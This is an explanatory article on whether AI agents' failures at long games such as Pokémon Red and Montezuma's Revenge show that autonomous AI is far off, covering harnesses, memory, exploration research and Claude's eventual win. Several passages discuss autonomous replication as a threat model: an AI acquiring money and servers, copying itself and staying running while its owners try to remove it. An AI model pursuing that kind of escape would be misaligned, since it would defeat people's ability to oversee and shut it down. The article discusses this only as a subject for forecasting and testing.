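# What long-horizon game failures reveal about the timeline for autonomous AI agents

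## The argument from game failures to slow timelines

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An agent is a language model working in a loop, repeatedly observing and acting until it meets a goal or the run ends. In 2025 several agents played long video games in public. They walked in circles, repeated actions that had already failed and lost track of what they had learned. Some observers concluded that AI able to operate in the world without people running it was still many years off, while others expected the agents to improve within months.

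Much of the discussion concerned one Twitch broadcast, Claude Plays Pokémon, which began in February 2025 and showed Anthropic's language model Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. In this 1996 Nintendo game, the player crosses a map of towns, caves and mazes, trains creatures to fight, and collects eight badges before a final series of battles.

### How a language model plays a game

A language model cannot see a screen or press a button by itself. It needs a harness (often called scaffolding), the software around the model that supplies its observations, tools, memory and permitted actions. At each step, the harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, sometimes with facts from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates. The model outputs some reasoning and an action. The harness presses the button, and the next screenshot shows the result.

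Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, from April 2025, describes a typical step. Claude wrote a paragraph saying it had met a wild Zubat, a bat-like creature, on its way to square (24,24) and should flee to save its strength. It then pressed one button and assessed the game again from the start. It received nothing between screenshots, so it never saw the character walking or heard it bump into a tree.

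Memory is a problem in long games because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at one step, its context window, and a long game soon produces more than that. Julian Bradshaw, in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), put one abandoned run at 35,000 actions, each with its own written reasoning. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary, and may also let the model keep notes in files to read later. Both methods lose information. A summary may leave out a detail that matters three hours later, and a false note misleads the model until something corrects it. Engadget reported that Claude once deleted its notes on a cave called Mt. Moon because it mistakenly believed it had already got through.

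A game score therefore measures a model and its harness together. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who built Claude Plays Pokémon, told Engadget that he could easily have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow. That would have tested only how well Claude follows instructions, which Anthropic already knew. He gave Claude only a little help: an overlay that made the map readable, a store of notes, and a second copy of Claude that criticised the notes.

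### Why researchers use games as tests

The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Hershey wanted to follow Claude through a long solo project, as an alternative to the usual benchmarks. Most benchmarks at the time consisted of short, separate questions, so a wrong answer to one had no effect on the next. A game like *Pokémon Red* is a long-horizon task, meaning that it takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so early choices and lost information matter much later.

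Games have practical advantages too. Badges and levels give an unambiguous score. The game starts from the same state every time, so researchers can compare successive models, as Hershey did with each major release of Claude. Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get the game going, while 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. An agent that loses a battle in a game only wastes some computing time, whereas one practising earning money or breaking into other people's servers could do real damage. Julian Togelius, a New York University professor who studies AI and games, also says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that games are interesting tests because they "reflect so much of human thinking".

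### The argument in three premises

In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains resources such as money and computing power, runs copies of itself, and keeps them running without human control. This worries safety researchers because switching off a single machine would not stop such a system.

The argument from games is about timelines, the field's word for forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Set out in full, it runs:

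1. Agents fail long games because they explore badly and forget what they have learned.
2. Surviving outside human control requires the same exploration and memory.
3. These weaknesses will last for years.

Therefore autonomous replication is far off.

The conclusion follows only on a strong reading of the premises. A system trying to survive on its own must need good exploration and a good memory, at roughly the level the games demand, rather than merely benefit from them. An agent might wander for three days in a maze and still be able to rent a server and copy some files to it, if that job is short and well documented. The weaknesses must also persist as both harnesses and models improve, since better note-keeping software would help an escaped system just as a better model would. If they do not persist, the argument shows only that the agents of 2025 could not replicate, not that agents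 will remain unable to over the next decade.

### What commentators concluded in 2025

In the press, Mashable's *Anthropic’s AI agent Claude is playing Pokémon* (March 2025) comes closest to making the full inference from game failures to slow timelines. Claude had needed 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, a stage that players on Reddit thought would take a child a few hours. The article granted that Claude had gone much further than earlier versions, but told people who warn that AI will soon take over the world that "we're nowhere close to that being a reality yet". It gave no date and no argument connecting Claude's slow progress to the timing of a takeover. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*, from the same month, claimed even less. It said that AI may one day take everyone's job but that the day "certainly isn't today", which is a claim only about the present.

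More careful versions of this argument appeared on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety. Bradshaw's post of March 2025 blamed Claude's trouble on poor memory and poor executive function, by which Bradshaw meant the handling of goals, priorities and attention. Claude reasoned well within a battle, but it could not pursue two aims at once, such as strengthening its team while moving forward, and it kept repeating familiar moves that failed instead of trying new ones. A friend whom Bradshaw quoted guessed that Claude would have got ten times further with some guidance from a person about once an hour. If that guess was right, the weakness mainly limited Claude's ability to work alone, which is the ability that matters for replication.

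Bradshaw's conclusion about timelines was nevertheless restrained. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Bradshaw wrote that the stream did not show that forecasts of AGI within two years were wrong, but that it did feel as though "some new paradigm" would have to arrive for them to be right. Readers of the post went further in both directions. One commenter called the stream "convincing evidence LLMs are far from AGI".

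Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, also from March 2025, gives a rough guess of 5 to 15 years until AGI. It argues that none of the known ways of improving language models will lead to AGI, which would have to come from a different approach. Ruthenis defined agency as staying on target over a long chain of inferences, even after the problem has grown far beyond the patterns a model has memorised, and held that language models were about as bad at this as they had been in the days of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The evidence included game-playing agents that got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident, and software agents that broke down on complex programs. The game streams were therefore only a small part of the argument. Ruthenis also expected the new approach, once somebody found it, to kill everyone within a year by default.

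Cole Wyeth's *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, posted in April 2025, was mainly about the time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. Extending METR's trend gave a horizon of one month of work between late 2028 and early 2031. Wyeth thought that important new ideas take at least a month and possibly as long as a doctoral thesis, and so put human-level AI between about mid-2030 and 2040, while professing radical uncertainty. Pokémon came up only when a reader asked what the world would look like if AGI were coming before 2030. Wyeth answered that Claude "would probably be better at Pokemon", and also listed more self-driving cars and some original discoveries by language models. Mainly, the discoveries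 would have changed Wyeth's mind. In 2026 Wyeth added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of the post.

Wyeth's answer is still useful because he correctly judges the evidence by how much more likely the failures were if timelines are slow than if they are fast. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude's trouble in early 2025 had a probability of 0.95 if AGI was more than five years away and 0.80 if it was nearer. Someone who began at even odds should then move only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, for the slower world. A large shift requires believing that an agent two or three years from human level would already have been playing well in March 2025. Another reader pressed Wyeth on this, asking how fast agents should improve at Pokémon if timelines are short, and whether a win in six months, a year or two years would count.

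Kaj Sotala reached a position similar to Ruthenis's without using the streams. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025) collects cases in which models failed at things a schoolchild could do. In one, OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe in the same way, even though its opponent urged it to try something different. Sotala inferred that language models do not generalise well enough to handle new situations, and that AGI within a few years was implausible without a breakthrough. He was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, would not change this, but lowered that to at most 30% after discussion with readers.

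None of these writers was forecasting autonomous replication. Mashable's writer was thinking of a takeover of the world, and the LessWrong writers mostly of AGI. Ruthenis came closest, with a footnote inviting readers to substitute "autonomous AI" if they preferred. A system might be able to copy itself between servers long before it could do everything a person can, so even a well-founded forecast of AGI in 2035 would leave the date of replication uncertain.

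Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the start, including commenters on Bradshaw's post. One thought language models were a single algorithmic improvement away from executive function, much as training on mathematics problems had recently improved their step-by-step reasoning, and would not have been surprised to see it solved within a year. Another predicted that *Pokémon Red* would be beaten in under three months, and that everyone who had lengthened their timelines because of the stream would have to change them back. A third argued that a task Claude does badly but not hopelessly gives a useful training signal, since there is some success to reinforce and plenty of room to improve.

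Forecasters also expected Claude to finish the game quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question opened on 11 March 2025 asked when it would do so (Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025)). When five people had answered, the median was 13 July 2025, with less than a 5% chance that Claude would take longer than the end of the year. Once eight had answered, the estimate was beyond 31 December. *On getting unstuck* (2026) recounts that Claude did finish, after more than a year of attempts. Google's Gemini had beaten the sister game *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 with the help of good scaffolding. Five forecasters are too few to represent anyone else, but their error shows that a person can be right to expect progress and badly wrong about which model will make it, and with how much help.

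### What evidence would test each premise

Poor vision is a strong alternative to the explanation that agents fail because they explore badly and forget. Togelius told NYU Tandon that a language model's difficulties in a game begin with working out what the pixels mean. Hershey gave Claude access to the game's memory partly because Claude misread the screen so often. To separate the causes, a researcher can change one part of the harness at a time, for example by describing the scene in words, drawing a map automatically or giving the agent more room for notes, and see which change helps the agent progress. Testing agents on games with no pictures, or on games the model has never read about, also helps.

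Comparisons with people also need care. Bradshaw compared Claude with an average human time of 26 hours for the whole game, but that figure comes from a website where players report their own times, and commenters objected that it leaves out everyone who gave up. One commenter remembered being stuck in the first room at age eight or nine because the exit was a carpet that didn't look like an exit.

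Tests of replication would provide the most direct evidence on whether survival requires the same abilities. Researchers can break the process into steps, try agents on each, and check whether the agents that do badly in games also fail there. A clear mismatch in either direction would suggest that the two tasks depend on different abilities. There is some reason to expect a mismatch. The same commenter pointed out that people who get stuck usually search the internet or ask someone, and Claude could do neither inside the game, while an AI system at large on the internet could do both. On the other hand, another commenter observed that studios test their games repeatedly to stop players from getting stuck, and nobody has done the same for an AI system trying to keep running on rented computers while their owners try to remove it.

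Whether the weaknesses last is a matter of dates: when an agent first finishes each game, with which harness, and after how much adjustment by its developers. Here the commentators of 2025 disagreed in advance about what a success would mean. Sotala wrote that later models' passing the same tests would be no evidence at all that they could reach AGI, and a commenter under Bradshaw's post expected to dismiss the eventual win at Pokémon as a product of training data and a careful harness. Probability theory sets a limit on this. Write *S* for slow timelines and *F* for failure at the game. Then

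P(*S*) = P(*S* | *F*) × P(*F*) + P(*S* | not *F*) × P(not *F*),

so the starting probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after a failure and after a success. If failure raises the probability of slow timelines, success has to lower it. Sotala's position is consistent only because it rests on a particular kind of success, in which a laboratory reads about a failure and trains the model to avoid it. A model that finished an unfamiliar game, with a plain harness and no special training, would be a different observation, and anyone who had counted the failures as evidence for slow timelines would have to count it against them.

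## Montezuma's Revenge: what research on hard exploration found

AI researchers had worked on a similar failure for years before Claude got lost in Mt. Moon. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game for the Atari 2600, the player searches an underground temple full of traps and collects keys to open doors. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reported that most published AI systems still averaged close to zero points on it. Within four years, another system had passed the human world record. The experiments in between help us judge later game failures because they separate several possible causes, such as an agent forgetting where it has been, being unable to undo a mistake, or not knowing that keys open doors.

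### Why early systems scored almost nothing

These systems were reinforcement learning agents, not language models. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network selects each action based on the image on the screen, and its rule for selecting actions is called a policy. A new policy acts almost at random, so the agent has to reach a reward by chance before it can learn anything.

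Random button-pressing soon scores a point in many Atari games, but it hardly ever does in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the first room, the player gets 100 points for fetching a key and 300 for opening a door, as *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, but nothing for the climbing and jumping in between. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). A reward signal that is zero at almost every step is called a sparse reward.

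A small calculation shows why random play fails here. Suppose reaching a reward takes 20 decisions, each with four options, only one of them right, and any mistake sends the player back to the start. A random player succeeds with probability 1/4²⁰, so it needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. Now suppose the game saves the player's progress after every five right choices. Each group of five takes an average of 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts, so all four groups take 4 × 1,024 = 4,096. The total falls because the player no longer has to repeat earlier successes, even though it still chooses at random.

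Researchers call Montezuma's Revenge a hard-exploration problem because useful feedback comes only after a long sequence of correct actions, which undirected trial and error almost never finds. More training helped surprisingly little. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) collected the results of the standard algorithms, some trained on up to 22 billion frames, or more than 11 years of continuous play. None scored above 2,500 points or finished the first level.

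*Pitfall*, another Atari game, was even harder. It has only 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Agents learned to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start, which avoids losing points but means they never find a treasure. The reward is deceptive because it leads the learner away from the best solution.

### Paying agents to be curious

Before 2019, the usual remedy was intrinsic motivation, which pays the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent then tries to maximise

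*r* = *e* + *i*,

where *e* is the reward from the game and *i* is the bonus. The simplest kind of bonus depends on a count of earlier visits. Bellemare and colleagues used

*i* = 0.05 / √(*N* + 0.01),

where *N* is the number of times the agent has already been in that situation. A new situation pays 0.5, one with a single earlier visit pays about 0.05, and one with a hundred pays 0.005. The agent therefore has a reason to go somewhere new even when its score has not moved for an hour.

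Plain counting fails on a video screen, since a moving enemy changes the picture and almost no picture ever recurs exactly. Bellemare and colleagues replaced *N* with an estimate that they named a pseudo-count. They trained a model to give each picture a probability, and measured how far that probability rose after the model saw the picture once more. If the probability is *ρ* before and *ρ′* after, the pseudo-count is

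*N* = *ρ*(1 − *ρ′*) / (*ρ′* − *ρ*).

A picture whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297 gets a pseudo-count of 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had probably been trained on many similar pictures already. With this bonus, an agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

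Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, measures novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, so its output for a given picture is arbitrary but always the same. The other learns to predict that output from the pictures the agent has met so far. The bonus is the squared prediction error,

*i* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²,

where *f* is the fixed network, *f̂* the one that learns, and *x* the picture. The error is small for familiar pictures and large for strange ones. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even agents that never received the game's own score found more than half the rooms, apparently because new rooms lie behind doors and the doors need keys.

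Burda and colleagues chose this prediction task to avoid the noisy-TV problem. Earlier curiosity-driven agents earned a bonus whenever they failed to predict what would happen next, so an agent facing a television showing random static would watch it forever, because static can't be predicted. Predicting a fixed function of the picture removes that source of error, but Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) warn in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that random network distillation can still treat random pictures as new. Another solution is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, which it can't do with static. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent rewarded this way made some progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

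### Detachment and derailment

By early 2019 the best curiosity-driven agents averaged around 11,500 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none scored above zero on *Pitfall* in the standard randomised test. Ecoffet and colleagues blamed these low scores on two faults, which are easiest to see in a maze.

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "detachment" for when an agent loses track of promising places it has already reached, and so never explores further from them. For example, an agent might begin every game at a doorway between a west maze and an east maze. It happens to go west first and gets halfway through, using up the bonuses along the corridor. Later it happens to go east, where the bonuses are fresh, and explores that maze completely. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the agent has no incentive to return, because the corridor leading there no longer gives a bonus and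 training on the east maze has overwritten much of what the network had learned about the west.

Suppose something does draw the agent back towards the middle of the west maze. Ordinary reinforcement learning mixes random actions into an agent's behaviour so that it keeps trying new things, including on the way back. If the route takes 100 precise steps and each step carries a 5% chance of a random action that ruins the attempt, the agent arrives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, which means roughly 170 attempts for each arrival. Failing to get back to a promising place because exploratory actions disrupt the trip is called derailment. Reducing the randomness makes the trip more reliable, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

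Detachment can occur in a language-model agent without any change to its network. If compaction drops the note about an unexplored passage on the second floor from the agent's context, the agent loses track of that passage.

### How Go-Explore works

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to remove both faults. It keeps a permanent list of the places it has reached, returns to one of them without exploring on the way, and then explores from there.

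The list needs a rule for when two pictures show the same place. Go-Explore shrinks each picture to a coarse grey image, 11 pixels by 8 in the first version, and puts all pictures with the same coarse image into one cell. The character standing a pixel further left usually falls into the same cell, while a different room gives a new one. If the cells are too fine, the list fills up with near-duplicates. If they are too coarse, different places merge and exploration stops. The list of cells is the archive, and for each cell it holds a saved copy of the game and the best route found so far. The program then repeats four steps:

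1. It chooses a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for promising cells, such as those it has seldom visited or those that recently led somewhere new.
2. It returns to that cell by loading the saved copy of the game, so no random action can interfere on the way.
3. It explores from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
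4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known cell if it has found a shorter or higher-scoring one.

This search produces a recording of button presses, which fails if anything in the game changes. The standard test deliberately introduces changes through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. Go-Explore therefore adds a phase called robustification, which trains a policy from the recordings. The agent first starts near the end of a recording, close to a reward. Once it has mastered that stretch, it starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning of the game. The finished policy plays from the screen alone, without the archive or saved copies.

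*First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the previous best was 11,618 and the average human score was 4,753. On *Pitfall*, Go-Explore averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463. No earlier system had scored a point on *Pitfall* under the same rules.

### Memory, resets and supplied knowledge

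Loading a saved game is a reset. It restores an earlier state of the environment, so a mistake can be undone without penalty. Go-Explore's success might have come from its memory, its resets, or knowledge its designers supplied. Other versions of the system help separate these explanations.

| System | Way of returning | Game-specific features | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
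| Previous best | none | no | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | reset | no | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with features | reset | yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with features, no resets | trained policy | yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | | | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The versions with features defined cells by facts about the game instead of a shrunken picture: the character's room and position and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the level and the keys held. Designers wrote small programs by hand to read these facts off the screen, in effect choosing which parts of the picture mattered. With the archive and the resets unchanged, this raised the score about 40-fold on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 15-fold on *Pitfall*. The average score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 1,731,645, also beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

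Without resets, a trained policy had to walk the character back to each chosen cell, and the score fell about 18-fold on *Montezuma's Revenge* and five-fold on *Pitfall*. Both scores were still far above human level, and they were still rising when training ended. Resets also achieve little by themselves. The planning algorithm UCT, which can try out moves inside the game program and undo them, scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* because there were too many possibilities to search.

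The contribution of memory is harder to isolate because no row of the table has an archive without either resets or features. The closest evidence comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only on success. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a count-based curious agent the same hand-made cells as Go-Explore, but neither the archive nor the resets. The agent found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its search, and never learned to grasp the object reliably. The archive and resets together clearly made the difference, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

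Outside games, an agent can keep an archive more easily than it can use resets. A text file is enough to record places visited and things tried, but an agent can reset only what it controls. For example, an AI system can restore a program from a backup but not an account that a hosting company has closed. A game result that depended on resets is therefore weak evidence about what the same agent could do in the real world, while a failure caused by the lack of an archive may disappear with better note-keeping software.

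Other systems soon passed human level in these games too. The AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual set, according to Grace's *Atari early* (2020). Ecoffet and colleagues point out, however, that the tests were easier and mostly free of randomness. The best score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge was still 43,791 in February 2023, when the Metaculus question *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) resolved.

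Mhammedi and Cohan have since raised the *Montezuma's Revenge* score to 196,312, and reached 101,972 on *Pitfall*. Their method keeps Go-Explore's resets but drops its cells. Many copies of the game run in parallel, playing at random in bursts of 3 to 20 steps. After each burst, any copy whose character has died restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy whose screen scores highest on a random-network measure of novelty. If every character dies, all the copies go back several bursts and try again. The search failed without the novelty measure, which is further evidence that resets alone are not enough. As in Go-Explore, a later phase turns the recordings into a policy that plays without resets. Apart from a few adjustments, such as switching off *Pitfall*'s clock during the search, Mhammedi and Cohan supplied no knowledge of the games, yet on *Pitfall* their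 system almost equalled the version of Go-Explore that had hand-made features.

### What people already know when they start

People also bring prior knowledge to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps. They built a simple game of ladders, enemies and keys in the style of *Montezuma's Revenge*, then made versions that hid different kinds of visual information without changing the underlying task. One version replaced the pictures with plain coloured blocks, so that nothing looked like a key or an enemy. Other versions gave objects misleading appearances or made them hard to tell from the background.

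Players finished the original game in about two minutes but took more than 20 minutes in the version that hid the most. General expectations were critical, such as the expectation that a distinct object is worth going to and that things that look alike will behave alike.

A large part of what looks like skill at exploring is therefore knowledge of how games and everyday objects usually work. A reinforcement learner that starts from random weights lacks this knowledge, so comparing its years of practice with a person's first half-hour makes it look worse than it should. A language model has been trained on text about keys, doors and ladders, and probably about the particular game as well. If it still gets lost, a lack of knowledge about such objects is unlikely to be the reason.

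### Putting a language model in charge of the archive

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) used that knowledge to replace Go-Explore's hand-written rules and random actions. The program gives GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the list of archived states and prompts it to choose the most promising one. The program then restores that state and lists what has already been tried there, and GPT-4 picks a short series of actions. GPT-4 also selects which of the new states are interesting enough to keep.

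They compared this with ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, and gave both the same number of steps. The games were these:

- In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations, and got there 70.8% faster on average than a systematic search.
- BabyAI is a grid of rooms with written instructions. On its hardest task, placing one object next to another, success rose from 48% with ReAct to 84%.
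- TextWorld is a set of text games about moving through rooms. In one that requires cooking a meal, success rose from 56% to 92%. In another, which hides a coin in a maze, Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded in 88% of runs, and every other method failed in all of them.

Lu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. In the cooking game, choosing archived states at random lowered success from 92% to 76%, and keeping every state in the archive lowered it to 64%. With random actions, success fell to zero, so the system needed the model's knowledge of what to do next. Each figure rests on 25 runs, so the margins of error are wide. Even with states chosen at random, the system did better than ReAct, so some of the gain probably came from simply having an archive and resets.

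Giving an agent more of its own history did not help. Reflexion, a method that has the model write down lessons from its previous attempt, did no better than ReAct in any of the three TextWorld games. Lu and colleagues suspect that the history became too long for the model to use. Their own archive stayed short because the model kept discarding entries. They also ran BabyAI with images instead of text, and success at opening a door fell from 64% to 8%. This supports the idea that some apparent failures of exploration are failures of vision.

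Intelligent Go-Explore still relies on restoring saved states. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) describes GLoW, a system that returns to a state by replaying the stored actions that led there. Replaying doesn't require a saved copy of the state, but it works only if the game can restart and responds the same way each time.

GLoW keeps whole playthroughs as well as single states. A language model reads the five best so far and gives each important state two values: the score already achieved by playing on from it, and the score the agent might achieve if it got past whatever stopped it. The second value works like a curiosity bonus, but the model bases it on what it reads about the obstacle instead of on visit counts. The agent then makes three attempts from the chosen state and compares them along the way to work out which actions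 mattered. In *Zork I*, a text adventure from about 1980, the agent reaches a cellar, where a troll kills it because it has no sword. Picking up the sword earns no points, so the agent learns to do it by comparing attempts rather than from the game's reward.

Kim and Hwang tested GLoW on ten text adventures with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and allowed 1,000 moves per game. GLoW scored higher than Intelligent Go-Explore on seven, the same on one and slightly lower on two. On *Zork I* it averaged 73.0 points against 44.3, and on *Ludicorp* 73.7 against 28.3. The best reinforcement learning system, XTX, reached 103.4 on *Zork I*, but it used 800,000 moves. All these agents received a list of the commands the game would accept, a considerable hint in a game with a vocabulary of 697 words. Each average comes from only three runs.

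A stronger model improved the results again. Kim and Hwang report in their conference slides for *Dual-scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-exploration Problems* that GLoW with the full-sized GPT-4.1 beat XTX on five of six games. Two kinds of failure remained. In *Zork I*, the model chose safe states early in the game over deeper, more uncertain ones. In *Deephome*, it solved a puzzle that opened the way to others, then went back to searching familiar areas. Kim and Hwang conclude that the model judges value well a few steps ahead but struggles with longer chains of cause and effect. The *Deephome* failure closely resembles Bradshaw's complaint that Claude kept returning to familiar moves in *Pokémon Red*, and poor vision cannot explain the *Deephome* failure because the game is all text. Models released in 2026 still made exploration errors on maps designed to expose such errors.

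## Pokémon Red: getting lost, taking notes and finally finishing

Claude played *Pokémon Red* without the resets that Go-Explore relied on, and its only archive was its own notes. A series of Claude models played the game on the same Twitch stream between February 2025 and May 2026. Viewers logged when each model passed each landmark, so there is a fairly detailed record of where the models got stuck and what got them moving again.

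### What Claude saw and what it could do

The harness sent Claude text from the game's memory along with each screenshot. In a starter version that David Hershey released publicly, this text gives the player's money, badges, coordinates, team and any on-screen dialogue, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), whose author had compared nine such harnesses.

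Claude had three tools. One pressed buttons, another found a path to any coordinates Claude named, and the third edited a knowledge base that served as long-term memory. *claude plays pokemon*, a description of the harness that quotes its instructions, lists four headings for the knowledge base: current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. The instructions told Claude that the harness would periodically replace its history with a summary, which it should read carefully. When unsure what to do next, Claude was to look up its earlier plans, explore nearby, ask the game's characters for hints and review its objectives.

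Hershey also told Claude to rely on its notes over its memory of the game. Claude had learned a great deal about *Pokémon Red* in training, but often misapplied it. For instance, it had learned that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, so it sometimes looked for a way to follow Route 4 around Mt. Moon, but there isn't one.

One turn of the loop counts as one step, however many buttons Claude presses in it.

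### The runs in order

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model on the public stream. In one run, it left Mt. Moon at step 21,496, about 16,000 steps after reaching the town before the cave, according to *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a play-money betting page on Manifold. Another run ended at about 35,000 steps because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill to continue the story. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes it walking in circles, re-entering the same buildings and writing that the game might be broken. In another public run, Claude won only three badges in more than 200,000 steps.

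Claude Opus 4 was quicker in mid-2025. It reached Lavender Town, well past the third badge, at about step 52,000, and went on to Celadon City. Two obstacles there stopped Claude models for months: the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with floor tiles that send the player sliding, and Erika's gym, which is behind a tree the player has to cut down.

Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, got past both. It then entered Silph Co., an office tower where the player needs a key card lying on the floor of an out-of-the-way room. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), written by a friend of Julian Bradshaw and edited by Bradshaw, puts the stay at just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for everything before it. The Safari Zone took another 8,000 steps. The Cinnabar Mansion, a ruined house where switches open some barriers and close others, took 112,000. At 230,000 steps, Opus 4.5 had all eight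 badges and was stuck in Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles.

Silph Co. and the mansion account for about 70% of those steps. Hershey, who built the harness, told The Information in early 2025 that the Safari Zone would be very hard for Claude, because the player must cross it in a limited number of steps and Claude was bad at finding short routes. It turned out to be one of the easier parts.

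Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May. Anthropic had released it on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026), and the write-up of its win appeared on 16 May, so the run lasted a month at most.

The number of steps the run took is uncertain. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives about 112,000 steps over multiple months. The duration can't be right, since the model had existed for only a month. The step count has probably been confused with that of Opus 4.5's stay in the Cinnabar Mansion, which is also given as 112,000. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* charts the run's progress but states no total in its text.

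### What changed in the harness for the winning run

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools, one to enlarge part of the screen and one to store screenshots to look at later. He also let it queue longer sequences of button presses in a single step, and press A several times in a row during dialogue and in menus.

The enlarging tool looks like a response to Victory Road, where the player pushes boulders onto floor switches that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had apparently failed to see. Opus 4.7 saw the switches without the tool but needed it to read the arrows on the sliding tiles in the Team Rocket Hideout. A stored screenshot once helped Opus 4.7 recognise a Pokémon Center, the building where the player's team recovers, after it had walked past and mistaken it for a shop. According to the write-up of the win, neither tool decided the outcome. A viewer who commented on the write-up thought the change to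 the A button mattered more, because it let Claude escape from random fights in fewer steps, which used less of its context window.

Earlier changes had made the harness less helpful. Hershey had removed the hints about what was on the screen, much of the general advice in the instructions, and the second copy of Claude that criticised the notes. He had also lifted limits on notes and button presses meant to prevent mistakes. Other changes, made before Opus 4.5's run, helped. The harness labelled sliding tiles as obstacles and waited for the character to stop sliding before it took a screenshot.

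Nobody has run Opus 4.6 in the harness that Opus 4.7 used, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the new tools. Comparing step counts doesn't resolve this either. Another commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 took fewer steps only because each step could hold more button presses, and that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

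### Why the runs got stuck

Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co. partly because it misread images. It rarely noticed the key card, even though the harness put a small text label on it, and when it did, it often dismissed the card as an unimportant character. It had also decided that objects lying on the ground were worthless. It eventually picked up the card for no apparent reason.

The switches in Victory Road are a similar case. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says Opus 4.6 failed there because of poor vision and Opus 4.7 succeeded because its vision was better. A commenter who had watched the stream disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 had noticed that one tile looked different and had sometimes guessed it was a switch, but usually took it for an item or decoration and went back to pushing boulders at random. If the commenter is right, Opus 4.6 saw the tile well enough but reasoned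 poorly about it. This account is more specific and fits what happened with the key card, so better vision is probably only part of the reason Opus 4.7 got through.

Go-Explore could also mistake one place for another when its cells were too coarse, but the Atari systems had no expectations that could distort what they saw. Opus 4.5, by contrast, made more visual mistakes when it thought it was close to its goal. During a long search for an elevator, Claude said it had found the doors when it was looking at a pair of tables. Knowledge of other games also caused errors. Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because the building had a blue roof, which later Pokémon games use for shops.

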